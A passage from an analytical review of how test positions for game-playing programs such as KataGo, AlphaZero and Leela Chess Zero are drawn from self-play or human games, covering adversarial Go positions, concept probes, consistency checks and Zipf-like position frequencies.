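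| Asian TV Cup finals | 10 of 20 (50%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |

Here KataGo does seem to do worse on games between programs than on games between people. With up to two stones, it failed in 37 of 39 program games and 33 of 40 human games. This is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. With one stone, it failed in 30 of 39 program games and 19 of 40 human games, and chance would produce a gap like that only about 1% of the time.

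But the other three programs show the opposite pattern. Lan and colleagues don't list their results by source, but they can be calculated from the two tables. If four programs average 57% on self-play and KataGo has 68%, the other three average (4 × 57 − 68) / 3, or about 53%. The same calculation for the Asian TV Cup gives 83%. KataGo's one-stone rate is therefore lower on the TV games than on self-play (50% against 68%), while the average for the other three is higher (83% against 53%). The games and the examiner are the same in both cases, so how hard a source is depends at least partly on the target. Someone who tested only KataGo might conclude that self-play positions are harder, while someone who tested only the other three would conclude the reverse.

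The LG Cup results need more caution than the rest because the two tables conflict. If KataGo failed in 80% of those games, the average over the four programs can't exceed 95%, but the published average is 96%. The gap is larger for evaluated positions. KataGo alone averaged 295,151 evaluations per LG Cup game, so the four-program average would be above 73,000 even if the other three had evaluated nothing, but the published average is 52,055. At least one of the LG Cup entries must be wrong or come from a different run. The comparison between self-play and the TV games doesn't use the LG Cup results.

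### A gap in strength between the players

Another explanation Lan and colleagues offer for the low rates in Master's games against human champions is that one player was much stronger than the other. Master lost none of the 60 games. When one side is far ahead, any program can identify the winner, so its value estimate is hard to distort. A losing move is also harder to provoke. At a threshold of 0.7, the target's new move must lower its win rate by at least 70 percentage points. Near the end of a game, a player who leads by half a point can lose that much win rate by giving away a single point, while a player who leads by 30 points has to let a large group die.

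The paper doesn't give KataGo's separate result for the 20 games between Master and the champions, but it can be calculated from the overall result. KataGo failed in 82% of the 99 games from the five main sources, or 81 games, and the four sources in its table account for 70 of those. That leaves failures in 11 of the 20 Master games, or 55%, well below the rate for the other four sources. This calculation assumes that the published figures describe the same runs, and the LG Cup entries cast some doubt on that.

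To check the explanation, Lan and colleagues generated uneven games. KataGo's 40-block network, with 800 simulations per move, played against its weaker 20-block network, whose simulation budget they varied. They generated 20 games at each budget and tested KataGo's network on altered positions from those games. When the weaker player had only five simulations, adding one stone did not produce a losing move in any of the 20 games. As the weaker player's budget grew and the games became more even, all the attacks succeeded more often.

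This is the best evidence in the paper about why sources differ. Every player was a version of KataGo, so the change can't be due to human play. However, the experiment varies more than the gap in strength. A weaker opponent also makes different mistakes, falls behind earlier and may lose sooner. Lan and colleagues don't report the score or the length of these games. The lead on the board may be the cause, and the gap in strength may matter only because it usually produces a big lead. Handicap games, which give the weaker player a head start, could separate the effect of the lead from that of the gap in strength.

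The gap in strength doesn't explain the whole table either. According to *AlphaGo*, a web page that collects the program's published games, AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11 in their full match and by 17 to 3 in the 20 published games. The full-match score corresponds to a gap of about 360 Elo points, yet the failure rates for these games are among the highest. Self-play has no gap, and its failure rates are lower. The gap may matter only when it is enormous, as it was between Master and the champions, or between 800 simulations and five.

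Master's games against people were also short. The results and move counts on the same page show that 45 of the 60 ended in resignation and that the average length was 187 moves. Fifty self-play games that DeepMind published in May 2017 averaged 268 moves, and all fifty ended in resignation. Lan and colleagues did not use these fifty games, but the difference in length matters for a test that begins with a game's last position. When a player resigns at move 130, large parts of the board may still be open, so a test that adds stones only in settled territory has fewer places to put them.

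### Failures from the end of the game

The search tends to find late failures, so the comparison between self-play and human games is mostly a comparison of late positions. This is an inference from the algorithm, because Lan and colleagues give no breakdown by move number. A self-play game and a human game that each contain a failure at move 240 both count as failures, even if one has fifty more failures in the first hundred moves and the other has none.

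The rule about settled territory supports the same conclusion. The test adds a stone only where KataGo predicts with high confidence who will own the point, which should rarely happen in the opening. So even if the search finds nothing late in a game and continues back to the first moves, it has few alterations left to try.

With one stone, dropping the rule raises KataGo's rate of losing moves from 68% to 80% on self-play games, from 45% to 60% on LG Cup games and from 50% to 75% on Asian TV Cup games. With up to two stones, all four sources in KataGo's table reach 100%, so that version of the test can no longer distinguish between them.

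The comparison therefore provides little evidence about openings, where a program's habits are easy to see. When Uberdude replayed 20 games between AlphaGo Zero and an older version of AlphaGo, five of the ten in which Zero had Black began with the same sequence. A test of opening positions might find a large difference between such games and human ones, or none, and Lan and colleagues' rates are compatible with either result.

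### Tests from the first 150 moves of professional games

*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* presents a newer set of Go tests, which uses candidate moves only from the first 150 moves of a game, a part that Lan and colleagues' search seldom reaches. The tests target a fine-tuned version of LoGos, a language model that recommends Go moves and explains them in words. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained LoGos on 10 million positions from games by professionals and top amateurs, using KataGo's analysis as the reference answer.

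On Ma and colleagues' own benchmark of 1,000 positions from such games, the smaller LoGos model chose one of KataGo's candidate moves 88.1% of the time. But KataGo lists up to ten candidates, and a KataGo network that imitates beginners scored 67.4%, so the test can't show whether a model reads a position accurately.

The newer tests require more precision. They concern atari, a move that leaves an enemy group one move away from capture. An atari is often sente, meaning the opponent has to answer it and the player keeps the initiative. But if the threatened stones are worth little, the opponent can give them up and play somewhere better.

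For the first test, a program searches the records for a group that a move A would put in atari. It then changes the location of one earlier stone so that A no longer does so. This gives two boards, X and Y, that differ by one stone. KataGo screens the candidates with a small search budget and then evaluates each move in the remaining ones with 1,000 visits. A pair stays in the test only if it meets conditions such as these:

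- on board X, A and an alternative move B are within 2 points of each other;
- on board Y, B is better than A by at least 4 points and at least 20 percentage points of win rate;
- the good moves (A and B on X, and B on Y) have win rates between 30% and 70%.

If a game is too one-sided, the program brings the win rates into range by adding the same moves to both boards, away from the fight, so some of the X boards are also altered positions. On average, moving one stone reduces A's win rate from 48.0% to 4.6%, while B's falls only from 52.9% to 48.6%. The moved stone has to change the right answer, unlike the stone that Lan and colleagues add, which should leave it unchanged.

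The second test uses positions in which A is a real atari but not sente. KataGo must rate another move at least 4 points better than A, and the opponent must gain at least 4 points more by playing elsewhere than by saving the threatened stones. The final set has 1,000 pairs for the first test and 500 positions for the second.

LoGos correctly labelled A as an atari on board X and as something else on board Y in only 14.6% of the pairs. In 58.1% it called A an atari on both boards. It recognised 58.0% of threats to groups of five or more stones, compared with 69.8% of threats to groups of two. The model seems to react to groups that look short of space without reliably working out how close they are to capture.

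The model was also bad at judging what the atari was worth. The evaluation counts a preference only when the model gives one move a win rate above 50% and the other a win rate below 50%. On board Y, the model showed such a preference between A and B in 8.7% of pairs, and it chose the better move in 19.5% of those, or about 17 out of 87. In the second test it was right in about 21 out of 45. When it wrongly labelled A as an atari on board Y and showed a clear preference, it favoured A 90.8% of the time. These counts are small, and they come from one model, fine-tuned for the study on 9,398 examples. They don't show how other language models, or LoGos before this extra training, would perform.

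The positions come from Andries Brouwer's *Database of Go Games* (2000), a public archive of more than 88,888 games, which it describes as games by Japanese professionals. The archive also contains 216 AlphaGo games, 101 of them self-play by the counts on the AlphaGo page. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* does not mention excluding them. The 216 games make up about 0.25% of the archive, so if they were included, a proportional draw would take about four of the 1,500 pairs and positions from them. This is effectively a test on human games, though some recent ones are by professionals who have studied with Go programs. LoGos also learned mostly from human games, so the test positions are much closer to its training data than to AlphaGo Zero's.

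Lan and colleagues' results can't supply the missing self-play half of the comparison. At a threshold of 0.7, their test for losing moves uses only positions in which the side to move has at least a 70% chance of winning. The newer tests use only positions in which the best moves have win rates between 30% and 70%, so the two studies can overlap only at exactly 70%. They also differ in target and task.

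### What a fair comparison would hold equal

A fair test would first have to match the self-play and human positions by phase of the game. Move number is only a rough guide to phase, because a game that ends at move 130 and one that ends at move 300 can look very different at move 120. The share of the board that KataGo rates as settled would be a better measure. The test would also draw positions evenly from the opening, the middle and the end instead of stopping at the first failure.

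The score would have to be equally close, and the tester should measure this in points, as *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* does in its first checks. Every position also needs the same rules and komi, the points White receives for moving second. Brouwer's archive includes games by the master Shusaku from the nineteenth century, when players used no komi, while the 2026 tests evaluate all their positions with a komi of 7.5. A game that was close without komi may therefore not be close in KataGo's evaluation.

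Matching the players' strength is harder, because no person plays as well as the finished AlphaGo Zero. But a program that learns from scratch reaches professional strength partway through training, so a tester could compare professional games with self-play games by networks of about the same strength. Lan and colleagues' 19 self-play games each come from a different stage of training, so their results can't separate the effect of self-play from that of the program's strength.

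Finally, each source needs far more games. A tester needs about 200 from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 80% and 90% at the 5% significance level. Each game should contribute one position, with the same number of alterations, so that long games don't get more chances to produce a failure. AlphaGo Zero has too few published games for this, so the test would need a program with a large public archive that identifies the network behind each game.

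## AlphaZero's chess games compared with human chess games

Lan and colleagues' Go test rarely covers the opening. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues studied chess openings in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). They trained AlphaZero for a million steps, each updating the network on 4,096 positions, and compared its opening moves during training with those in five centuries of human games.

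The human games come from ChessBase, a commercial collection. Few early games survive, so the sample has only 135 from 1400 to 1800 and 1,175 from 1800 to 1850. From 1900 on, it has about 10,000 games per decade, and those after 1970 are from the highest-rated players.

### White's first move

McGrath and colleagues measure the variety of first moves by their entropy, in bits:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

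For human games, p(a) is the share of games that begin with move a. For AlphaZero, it is the probability the network assigns to the move before any search. The entropy would be log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, if White's 20 legal first moves were all equally likely, and 0 if every game began with the same move. The last column of the table gives 2 to the power H, the number of equally likely moves that would produce the same entropy.

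| Source | Entropy (bits) | Equally likely moves |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top human games, end of the 20th century | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| AlphaZero, before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero, after a million steps (three runs) | 2.76 to 3.02 | 6.8 to 8.1 |

Human openings became more varied over time. Most of the earliest recorded games begin with 1. e4, a two-square advance of the pawn in front of White's king, and other first moves became popular much later. AlphaZero played every possible first move at the start of its training and narrowed its choice as training continued.

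AlphaZero's choice of opening moves narrowed suddenly during training. For the first 25,000 training steps, the network gave all moves roughly equal probability. By 60,000 steps, the combined probability of four standard replies to 1. e4 had risen from 20% to 80%. Opening positions from before this change are close to random, so a tester who wants recognisable openings has to leave out the first few per cent of the run.

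The table's figures for AlphaZero and for people can be compared for the direction of change, but not for the amount of variety. AlphaZero's network learns from training games in which noise and random sampling keep every first move in play, so even poor moves retain some probability. The human figures count moves that many different players chose. The table therefore doesn't show that the trained AlphaZero plays more varied openings than people do.

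### Different openings from the same program

AlphaZero can favour different openings when it is retrained from a different random start. McGrath and colleagues compared four training runs on the Ruy Lopez, which begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5. Black's traditional reply is 3...a6, which attacks White's bishop with a pawn. The main alternative is 3...Nf6, the Berlin defence. The table shows the network's probability for each reply at the end of training.

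| Training run | 3...a6 | 3...Nf6 (Berlin) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 89.2% | 5.5% |
| Second | 2.0% | 92.8% |
| Third | 4.6% | 88.9% |
| Fourth | 85.8% | 7.7% |

People long thought the Berlin Defence was slightly worse for Black. It became fashionable after Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, began playing it at the highest level. In two of the four runs, AlphaZero settled on it soon after learning the basics of the game. McGrath and colleagues see little theoretical difference between the two replies, which may be why the runs differ.

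The disagreement matters to a tester even if both moves are equally good. In the Ruy Lopez, the second network gives the Berlin 17 times the probability that the first does. A test built from the second run's records would therefore contain many positions that the first run seldom reaches, even though the same program produced both. If human openings are compared with the self-play of only one run, the comparison can't show whether a difference holds for AlphaZero in general or arose by chance in that run.

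### Why the concept tests used human games

McGrath and colleagues also tested whether AlphaZero's network represents ideas that people use to describe chess, such as king safety or a threat to the queen. At each layer, the network turns a position into 16,384 numbers. The researchers fitted a formula, called a linear probe, that predicts the value of one concept from a weighted sum of these numbers. If the probe predicts the concept well on new positions, the layer contains information about that concept in an easily readable form.

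The positions come from 100,000 human games drawn at random from ChessBase. After removing duplicates, McGrath and colleagues used up to 100,000 positions to fit each probe and, for concepts with a numerical score, another 30,000 to test it. They took the concepts from Stockfish 8's evaluation function and from 116 definitions of their own. In a network trained for at least 64,000 steps, the probes explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score from the tenth layer on.

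Testing every version of AlphaZero on the same human games was a good way to see how the network changed during training. Each version plays different games, so if each had been tested on its own self-play, a concept might have become easier to predict only because the positions had changed. With a fixed set of human positions, any change in how well a concept can be predicted must come from the network.

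The cost is that the probes measure how well AlphaZero represents human concepts in positions from human games. They can miss an idea that AlphaZero uses mainly in positions that people rarely reach. The score itself also depends on the positions, because it compares the probe's error with how much the concept varies in the sample:

r² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the concept)

Suppose a probe for Stockfish's score has a mean squared error of 1 on both human and self-play positions. If the score's variance is 4 in the human games, r² is 0.75. If the self-play games are more evenly balanced and the variance is only 2, r² falls to 0.5, although the probe is no less accurate. A probe's errors can also cluster in one kind of position. McGrath and colleagues examined the most extreme errors of their probe for Stockfish's score. In 12 of these, the probe's estimate was more favourable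 to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange of queens. A collection with more unfinished exchanges would give a lower r².

A few opening positions recur very often in both human and machine games, but each counts at most once after duplicates are removed. The probe results therefore describe a broad range of human positions rather than the mix a player meets from game to game.

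Matches between versions of AlphaZero show how the choice of positions can affect a measurement of progress. Kramnik chose ten sharp, tactical openings and ten quiet ones, and the versions from 64,000 and 128,000 training steps played 1,000 games from each set. The later version won 53.7% of the tactical games but 37.8% of the quiet ones, mainly because many more quiet games were drawn. The estimated gap in strength was 152 Elo points with the tactical openings and 123 with the quiet ones.

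### AlphaZero's positions inside its own network

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess knowledge in AlphaZero that people lack, so they needed positions from its own games. They generated 1,308 games with the trained program, starting from positions in the *Encyclopaedia of Chess Openings*, a catalogue of human openings, so that the program would not repeat itself. AlphaZero might never have chosen some of these openings, so the games can show how its play differs from human play after the starting positions, but not which openings it would choose.

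Schut and colleagues took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They ran both sets through the same AlphaZero network and recorded the numbers each position produced at a given layer. Each position's numbers form one row, so each set becomes a matrix with 17,184 rows.

Schut and colleagues then calculated the rank of each matrix, which is the number of independent directions among its rows. For example, the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have rank 2, because the third is the sum of the first two and adds no new direction. They treat the rank as a rough indication of how many concepts a set of positions brings out in the network.

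| Part of the network | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19, before the policy and value parts divide | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 23, in the policy part | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At the input, AlphaZero's positions are no more varied than the human ones. Deeper in the network, AlphaZero's positions have a rank about 5% higher at layer 19 and 3% higher at layer 23. The ranks are almost the same in the value part, at 64 for both sets in one layer and 86 against 88 in the next. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's games probably contain something that human games lack.

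This is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of position in these chess studies, but it is modest evidence. The published ranks come without a margin of error, and a direction can raise the rank without corresponding to a useful chess idea. Familiarity could also explain the gap, since AlphaZero's network learned from self-play and may represent such positions in finer detail than human ones. A tester could check this by running both sets through a network trained on human games. If the human positions then had the higher rank, the gap would reflect each network's training more than the knowledge in the games.

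### Finding concepts that human games bring out less

A difference in rank doesn't identify any particular concept. To find candidate concepts, Schut and colleagues first selected positions from AlphaZero's games where the final network and a version 75 Elo points weaker chose different moves. This left 3,974 positions whose best move AlphaZero had probably learned late in training.

In each position, they ran a search and compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that it had also explored. They assumed that a concept explains the preference and that a vector v (a list of weights, one for each number in the layer) can represent it. Let z⁺ be the network's numbers at some depth t in the preferred line, and z⁻ the numbers at the same depth in a worse one. They looked for the vector with the smallest total of absolute weights that satisfies

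v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every depth t

The product v · z scores how strongly the concept is present. In this version, the preferred line must score at least as high as the worse one at every step. For plans that avoid something, it must score no higher than the worse one at each step. Keeping the total of the weights small simplifies the vector by setting most of them to zero.

Many vectors found this way describe only a single position, so Schut and colleagues tested whether another network could learn each concept from examples. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples, then measured whether it agreed with the final version more often on the rest. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

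Control students trained on other positions from AlphaZero's games and improved much less. These positions came from AlphaZero's games rather than human ones because the play was better and the positions were closer to the network's training data. The control positions had to be similarly familiar to the network, so that a student couldn't do worse simply because it trained on unusual positions. McGrath and colleagues had used human games for a different purpose, to keep the positions fixed while the network changed.

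The last filter compares each concept with the two sets of games. Schut and colleagues extracted the main directions from the human matrix and from the AlphaZero matrix, and tried to rebuild the concept vector from the first k directions of each:

novelty = (error using human directions) − (error using AlphaZero's directions)

If the errors are 0.40 and 0.31, the novelty score is 0.09. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every value of k tested. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. Of 1,000 original candidates, about 24 would pass the teaching test, and 17 or 18 of those would also pass the novelty test.

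A positive score means that the concept can be reconstructed better from AlphaZero's games than from human games, though it may still appear in human games. One concept that passed includes a bishop move that provokes an opposing pawn into advancing and leaving a weakness. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that people already use this idea, but they consider the follow-up more original because AlphaZero's analysis includes giving up the queen for two lesser pieces and a lasting positional advantage.

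### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero's puzzles

To test whether people could learn the concepts, Schut and colleagues turned examples from AlphaZero's games into puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the reference answer. They kept a position only if games that AlphaZero played from it ended roughly as its network had predicted, and if its evaluation stayed stable along the lines it analysed. The final network also had to choose a different move than the version saved after 512,000 training steps did. They manually removed positions with known solutions, such as those in endgame tables.

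Four grandmasters took part: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first spent two hours on puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. They then had an hour to study AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles, and finally two hours to solve new puzzles on the same concepts. The published scores are percentages, converted below to numbers of correct answers. The players are anonymous and not listed in the order above.

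| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's analysis and 24 of 52 afterwards, an increase from 25% to 46%. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time if the answers were independent, but they aren't, because each player gave many of them and puzzles on the same concept are similar.

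Schut and colleagues describe no human control group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and the researchers acknowledge that difficulty may have varied. The players may also have improved through practice, or learned a general habit, such as looking for quiet moves that gain space, rather than the specific concepts. A second group that solved both sets without seeing the analysis in between would have shown how much players improve without it. Giving half the players the sets in reverse order would have shown whether one set was easier.

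The scoring also required more than good chess. A grandmaster's answer counted only if it matched AlphaZero's move and the written reasoning was correct. Schut and colleagues did not require AlphaZero's move to be clearly better than the alternatives, because that would have favoured tactical puzzles over strategic ones. In one drawn position, AlphaZero forced the draw at once, but a grandmaster objected that other moves also kept the draw without risk and gave White a chance to go wrong.

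Schut and colleagues suggest that such disagreements come from the way AlphaZero learned. It always played an opponent as strong as itself, so it gained little by setting problems that only a weaker player would fail to solve, whereas people have good reason to set them. If this is right, human records should contain more long struggles in drawn positions, and self-play records more positions in which both sides have settled for the draw.

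### Tests that need no reference answer

A test that uses AlphaZero's own moves as the reference answers can't reveal AlphaZero's mistakes. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) avoids this problem by comparing a program's answers with each other. If the rules of chess guarantee that two positions have the same value, a program that evaluates them differently must be wrong about at least one, even if nobody knows which.

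Their main target is Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design, with 400 simulations per position. They use four checks:

- **Forced move.** If a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change who should win.
- **Mirrored position.** If White and Black swap positions and the turn passes to the other side, the player to move should have the same chances as before.
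- **Turned board.** Without pawns or castling, direction has no meaning in chess, so rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.
- **Recommended move.** If the program plays the move it considers best, its evaluation should stay about the same.

The first three follow from the rules. The fourth is looser. A program's evaluation can become slightly more certain as the game nears its end, so small differences don't count as failures.

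A failure also sets a minimum for the program's error. If two positions have the same true value but the program's evaluations differ by D, at least one evaluation must be wrong by D/2 or more, so its value error is at least D²/4. For example, a difference of 1 means a value error of at least 0.25 in one of the positions. The actual error may be much larger. If the program gives both positions the same wrong evaluation, the check doesn't detect the error.

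For three of the checks, Fluri and colleagues took 400,000 middlegame positions from Caissabase, a collection of master-level games. All the positions came after move 15 and still had many pieces on the board. Positions without pawns are rare in such games, so for the check that used turned boards, they generated 200,000 artificial positions in which each side had the same four pieces. None of the positions in either set came from self-play.

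The table shows how often Leela's two evaluations differed by more than a given amount, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Check | Source | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned board | Artificial | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | Human games | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | Human games | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirrored position | Human games | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

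Large failures are rare, but even 0.03% of 400,000 positions is about 120. In one position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After Black played the move, Leela's estimate fell to 0%, because White could now force checkmate.

The rotated and reflected boards have the highest failure rate, but much of the difference may come from the check itself rather than from their unfamiliar positions. AlphaZero's network always receives the board from the point of view of the player to move. If Leela's does the same, a mirrored position gives it almost the same input as the original, while a rotated board gives it a quite different one. Fluri and colleagues also tried seven rotations and reflections of each artificial board and recorded the largest difference, which gave Leela more chances to fail.

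### More search and harder positions

Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check with different search budgets.

| Simulations | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 1,600 | 1.0% | 0.06% | under 0.01% |
| 3,200 | 0.5% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

The first hundred simulations remove most of the large failures. Progress is slower after that. Increasing search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 simulations, reduces differences above 0.1 by a factor of about five. These figures cover a much wider range of search budgets than Lan and colleagues' Go results, which stop at 50 simulations. But they measure a different kind of failure, so we can't infer from them how KataGo would do on altered positions with more search.

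Fluri and colleagues also searched for failures. They started with random pawnless boards, selected those on which Leela's evaluation changed most when the board was rotated 180 degrees, and combined and altered them to make new ones. With 1,600 simulations, the two evaluations differed by more than 0.5 on 0.2% to 0.5% of the positions found this way, compared with 0.05% of randomly generated boards. As with the altered Go positions, the failure rate depends heavily on whether the tester samples positions or searches for failures.

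Programs of equal strength can also differ in consistency. Fluri and colleagues tested two versions of Stockfish, one with a neural network and one with an older evaluation function written by people, and gave each enough search to match Leela's strength. The network version failed the recommended-move check by more than 0.5 in 1.1% of positions, and the older version in 0.2%. The older version needed about 50 times as much search to reach the same strength, which probably explains its better consistency. With equal search, it was about as inconsistent as the network version, or more so. Stockfish converts its scores to the −1 to 1 scale differently from Leela, so its rates can't be compared with those in the tables.

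These checks would suit a direct comparison of self-play and human positions because they don't rely on a stronger program as a judge, which could share the errors of the program being tested. A tester could run the forced-move and mirrored-position checks on positions from Leela's self-play and from human games, matched for phase, material and closeness of the score. A higher failure rate on the human positions would be evidence that Leela evaluates unfamiliar positions less reliably.

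### Choosing between human and self-play positions

Human games are the natural source of test positions for a program that people use to analyse their own games, because they contain the kind of positions the program will be given. Tests usually leave out some positions, which can make the match less exact. *Chessformer* (2026) tests how well a network predicts human moves on 884,049 positions from fast online games. It omits the first ten moves of each game, which a network can easily memorise, and positions after a player has run short of time. Fluri and colleagues use only positions after move 15. Both tests therefore leave out the early moves, where the differences that McGrath and colleagues describe are easiest to see.

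Games between people are a less exact guide to the positions a program meets when it plays against people. The program makes half the moves, and if it is much stronger, the game soon becomes one-sided. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes a similar effect in 6,250 games between a language model and Stockfish. Positions that Stockfish evaluated as more than 2.5 pawns better for either side were so common that the training procedure kept only a fifth of them. The rest of the training pool was 210,000 positions from human games and 115,000 puzzles. A tester interested in play against people would do best to collect games between the program and people, and to keep the one-sided positions in proportion.

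Self-play records are the better source for finding what a program has learned beyond human practice, which is how Schut and colleagues used them. But self-play can also leave out positions that people reach regularly. Braun excluded the last part of very long games from his chess program's main training targets and searched those positions less deeply. The program then had little practice in turning an advantage into a win, so more games reached the move limit unfinished, and their unreliable results made the training data even worse. A test drawn only from the positions he kept for training would have missed the weakness this rule caused.

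The choice of source also affects what counts as the right answer. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) examines positions that Stockfish rates as equal, using 26.4 million human games from one month and 25.0 million from another. In some of these positions, one side consistently scored better even after adjusting for the players' ratings, and the other side spent longer thinking. The study doesn't compare human positions with self-play positions, but it shows that a value of 0 can be right for strong programs and still predict human results poorly. A program that gives one side a small advantage in such a position would be marked wrong against Stockfish's evaluation, although it might predict human results better.

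## How often each position occurs in self-play records

McGrath and colleagues counted each chess position only once. How much this choice matters depends on how unevenly positions occur. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, measured this unevenness for AlphaZero-style programs in four small games and looked at how the programs' errors vary with how often a position occurs.

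They sorted the positions in the programs' training games from most to least frequent. A position's place in that list is its frequency rank, n. In Connect Four and in Pentago, a game of five-in-a-row on a board with rotating quarters, the frequency S(n) falls as a power of the rank:

S(n) ∝ 1 / n^α

The exponent α lies between about 0.8 and 1.0. Word frequencies in ordinary text follow the same pattern, which linguists call Zipf's law, with an exponent near 1. At α = 1, the position at rank 1,000 occurs 1/1,000 as often as the most common one, compared with about 1/250 as often at α = 0.8.

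The exponent depends more on the game than on the program. It ranges from about 0.75 to 1.05 across the four games, but its standard deviation among networks of different sizes playing the same game is at most 0.02.

### Why branching produces the pattern

In a hypothetical game, every position has ten legal moves, the players choose at random, and no two move orders lead to the same position. After one move there are 10 positions, each in a tenth of the games. After two moves there are 100, each in a hundredth of the games, and after three there are 1,000, each in a thousandth. When the positions are sorted from most to least frequent, ranks 1 to 10 have frequency 1/10, ranks 11 to 110 have 1/100, and ranks 111 to 1,110 have 1/1,000. Each time the rank grows about tenfold, the frequency falls tenfold, which is a power law with exponent 1.

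Neumann and Gros prove this for any number of moves b. If every game lasts K moves, the share of all occurrences that belongs to the position at rank n is at least

1 / (K · ((b − 1)n + b))

and less than b times that amount. For large n, both limits are proportional to 1/n.

The curve for this ideal game is a staircase. The rules of a real game smooth it because some positions have fewer legal moves than others and different move orders can lead to the same board. When Neumann and Gros simulated random play in Connect Four and Pentago, most of the steps merged into a power law with a slightly different exponent.

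Preferences between moves also smooth the steps. If a game offers two moves at every turn and a player chooses one of them 70% of the time, the four positions after two moves have frequencies of 49%, 21%, 21% and 9% instead of 25% each. The most common of these occurs more often than the rarer position after one move, which has a frequency of 30%. If a player nearly always makes the same choice, the steps return, and the first step consists of the positions from one game repeated many times.

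Openings in human games follow the same law. Blasius and Tönjes (2007), in *Zipf law in the popularity distribution of chess openings*, counted move sequences up to 40 plies deep in 1.4 million chess games. The number of sequences that occur more than m times falls as m to the power −1.04, so a sequence's frequency falls as its popularity rank to the power of about −0.96. In their model, each move splits the games that reached a position into shares, and a sequence's popularity is the total number of games multiplied by all the shares along the sequence. They show that many ways of splitting the games produce the same law, provided the splitting is similar at every depth. *Weiqi games as a tree* (2015) reports the same pattern for openings in human Go games.

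Random players, people and trained programs all produce similar curves, so the curve is almost useless for judging how well anyone played. Two records can also have identical curves but few positions in common. The AlphaZero training runs that differed over the Berlin defence may well be an example.

In the chess data, games soon stop repeating each other. After 12 plies, the most popular 23% or so of openings account for 80% of the games, but beyond about 15 plies, rarely played sequences account for most games. Blasius and Tönjes estimate this depth as roughly 1 + ln N for N games, so a much larger archive increases it only slightly. If AlphaZero's 44 million chess training games branched as human games do, the formula gives a depth of about 19 plies.

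### Temperature and the variety of a record

The temperature can greatly change the shape of the curve. Neumann and Gros's programs ran 300 simulations per move. The table shows how often a program following the move rule from the first section would choose the less-visited move in two invented searches.

| Temperature | 160 visits against 140 | 240 visits against 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 20% |
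| 0.5 | 43% | 6% |
| 0.05 | 6% | about one in a trillion |

At a temperature of 0.05, the program departs from its top-ranked move only when the search is almost evenly divided between moves. When Neumann and Gros lowered the temperature in Connect Four, the programs began to repeat whole games. The positions in those games form flat steps at the top of the frequency curve, and the rest of the curve falls more steeply than before. Below 0.05, the steps account for 75% to 90% of all positions visited. A tester who collects games at match settings may therefore get a large file with few distinct positions.

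Neumann and Gros also used a solver to check whether a higher temperature led to worse moves. They counted a move as optimal if it kept a forced win or, where there was no win, a draw. The probability of an optimal move stayed constant up to a temperature of about 0.5 and fell above that. The exponent changed at temperatures below 0.5 and stayed roughly fixed at higher ones.

A temperature near 0.5 is therefore a good choice for generating new Connect Four games with these programs. Lower values reduce variety without improving the moves, and higher values make the moves worse while barely changing the exponent. The threshold could differ for other games and search budgets. The measure also counts slow and fast wins as equally good, so it can miss some loss of quality.

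In matches, temperature also changed how fast playing strength grew with network size, even in the range where the moves were equally good. Neumann and Gros conclude that the position distribution itself affects how much strength a larger network gains. This is a good reason to state the temperature with any rating and any test set drawn from a record.

### Higher error on rarer positions

Neumann and Gros pooled Connect Four positions from the training games of several networks and used a solver to find the exact value of each. The networks' average value error rises with rank, from the most common positions to the rarest. Larger networks have lower errors. The error also rises with rank when each network is scored on its own training games, using the results of those games as the reference.

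Surprisingly, the networks are most accurate on common positions, which take the solver longest to calculate exactly. The solver's time falls exponentially with rank because rarer positions usually come later in the game, when fewer continuations are left.

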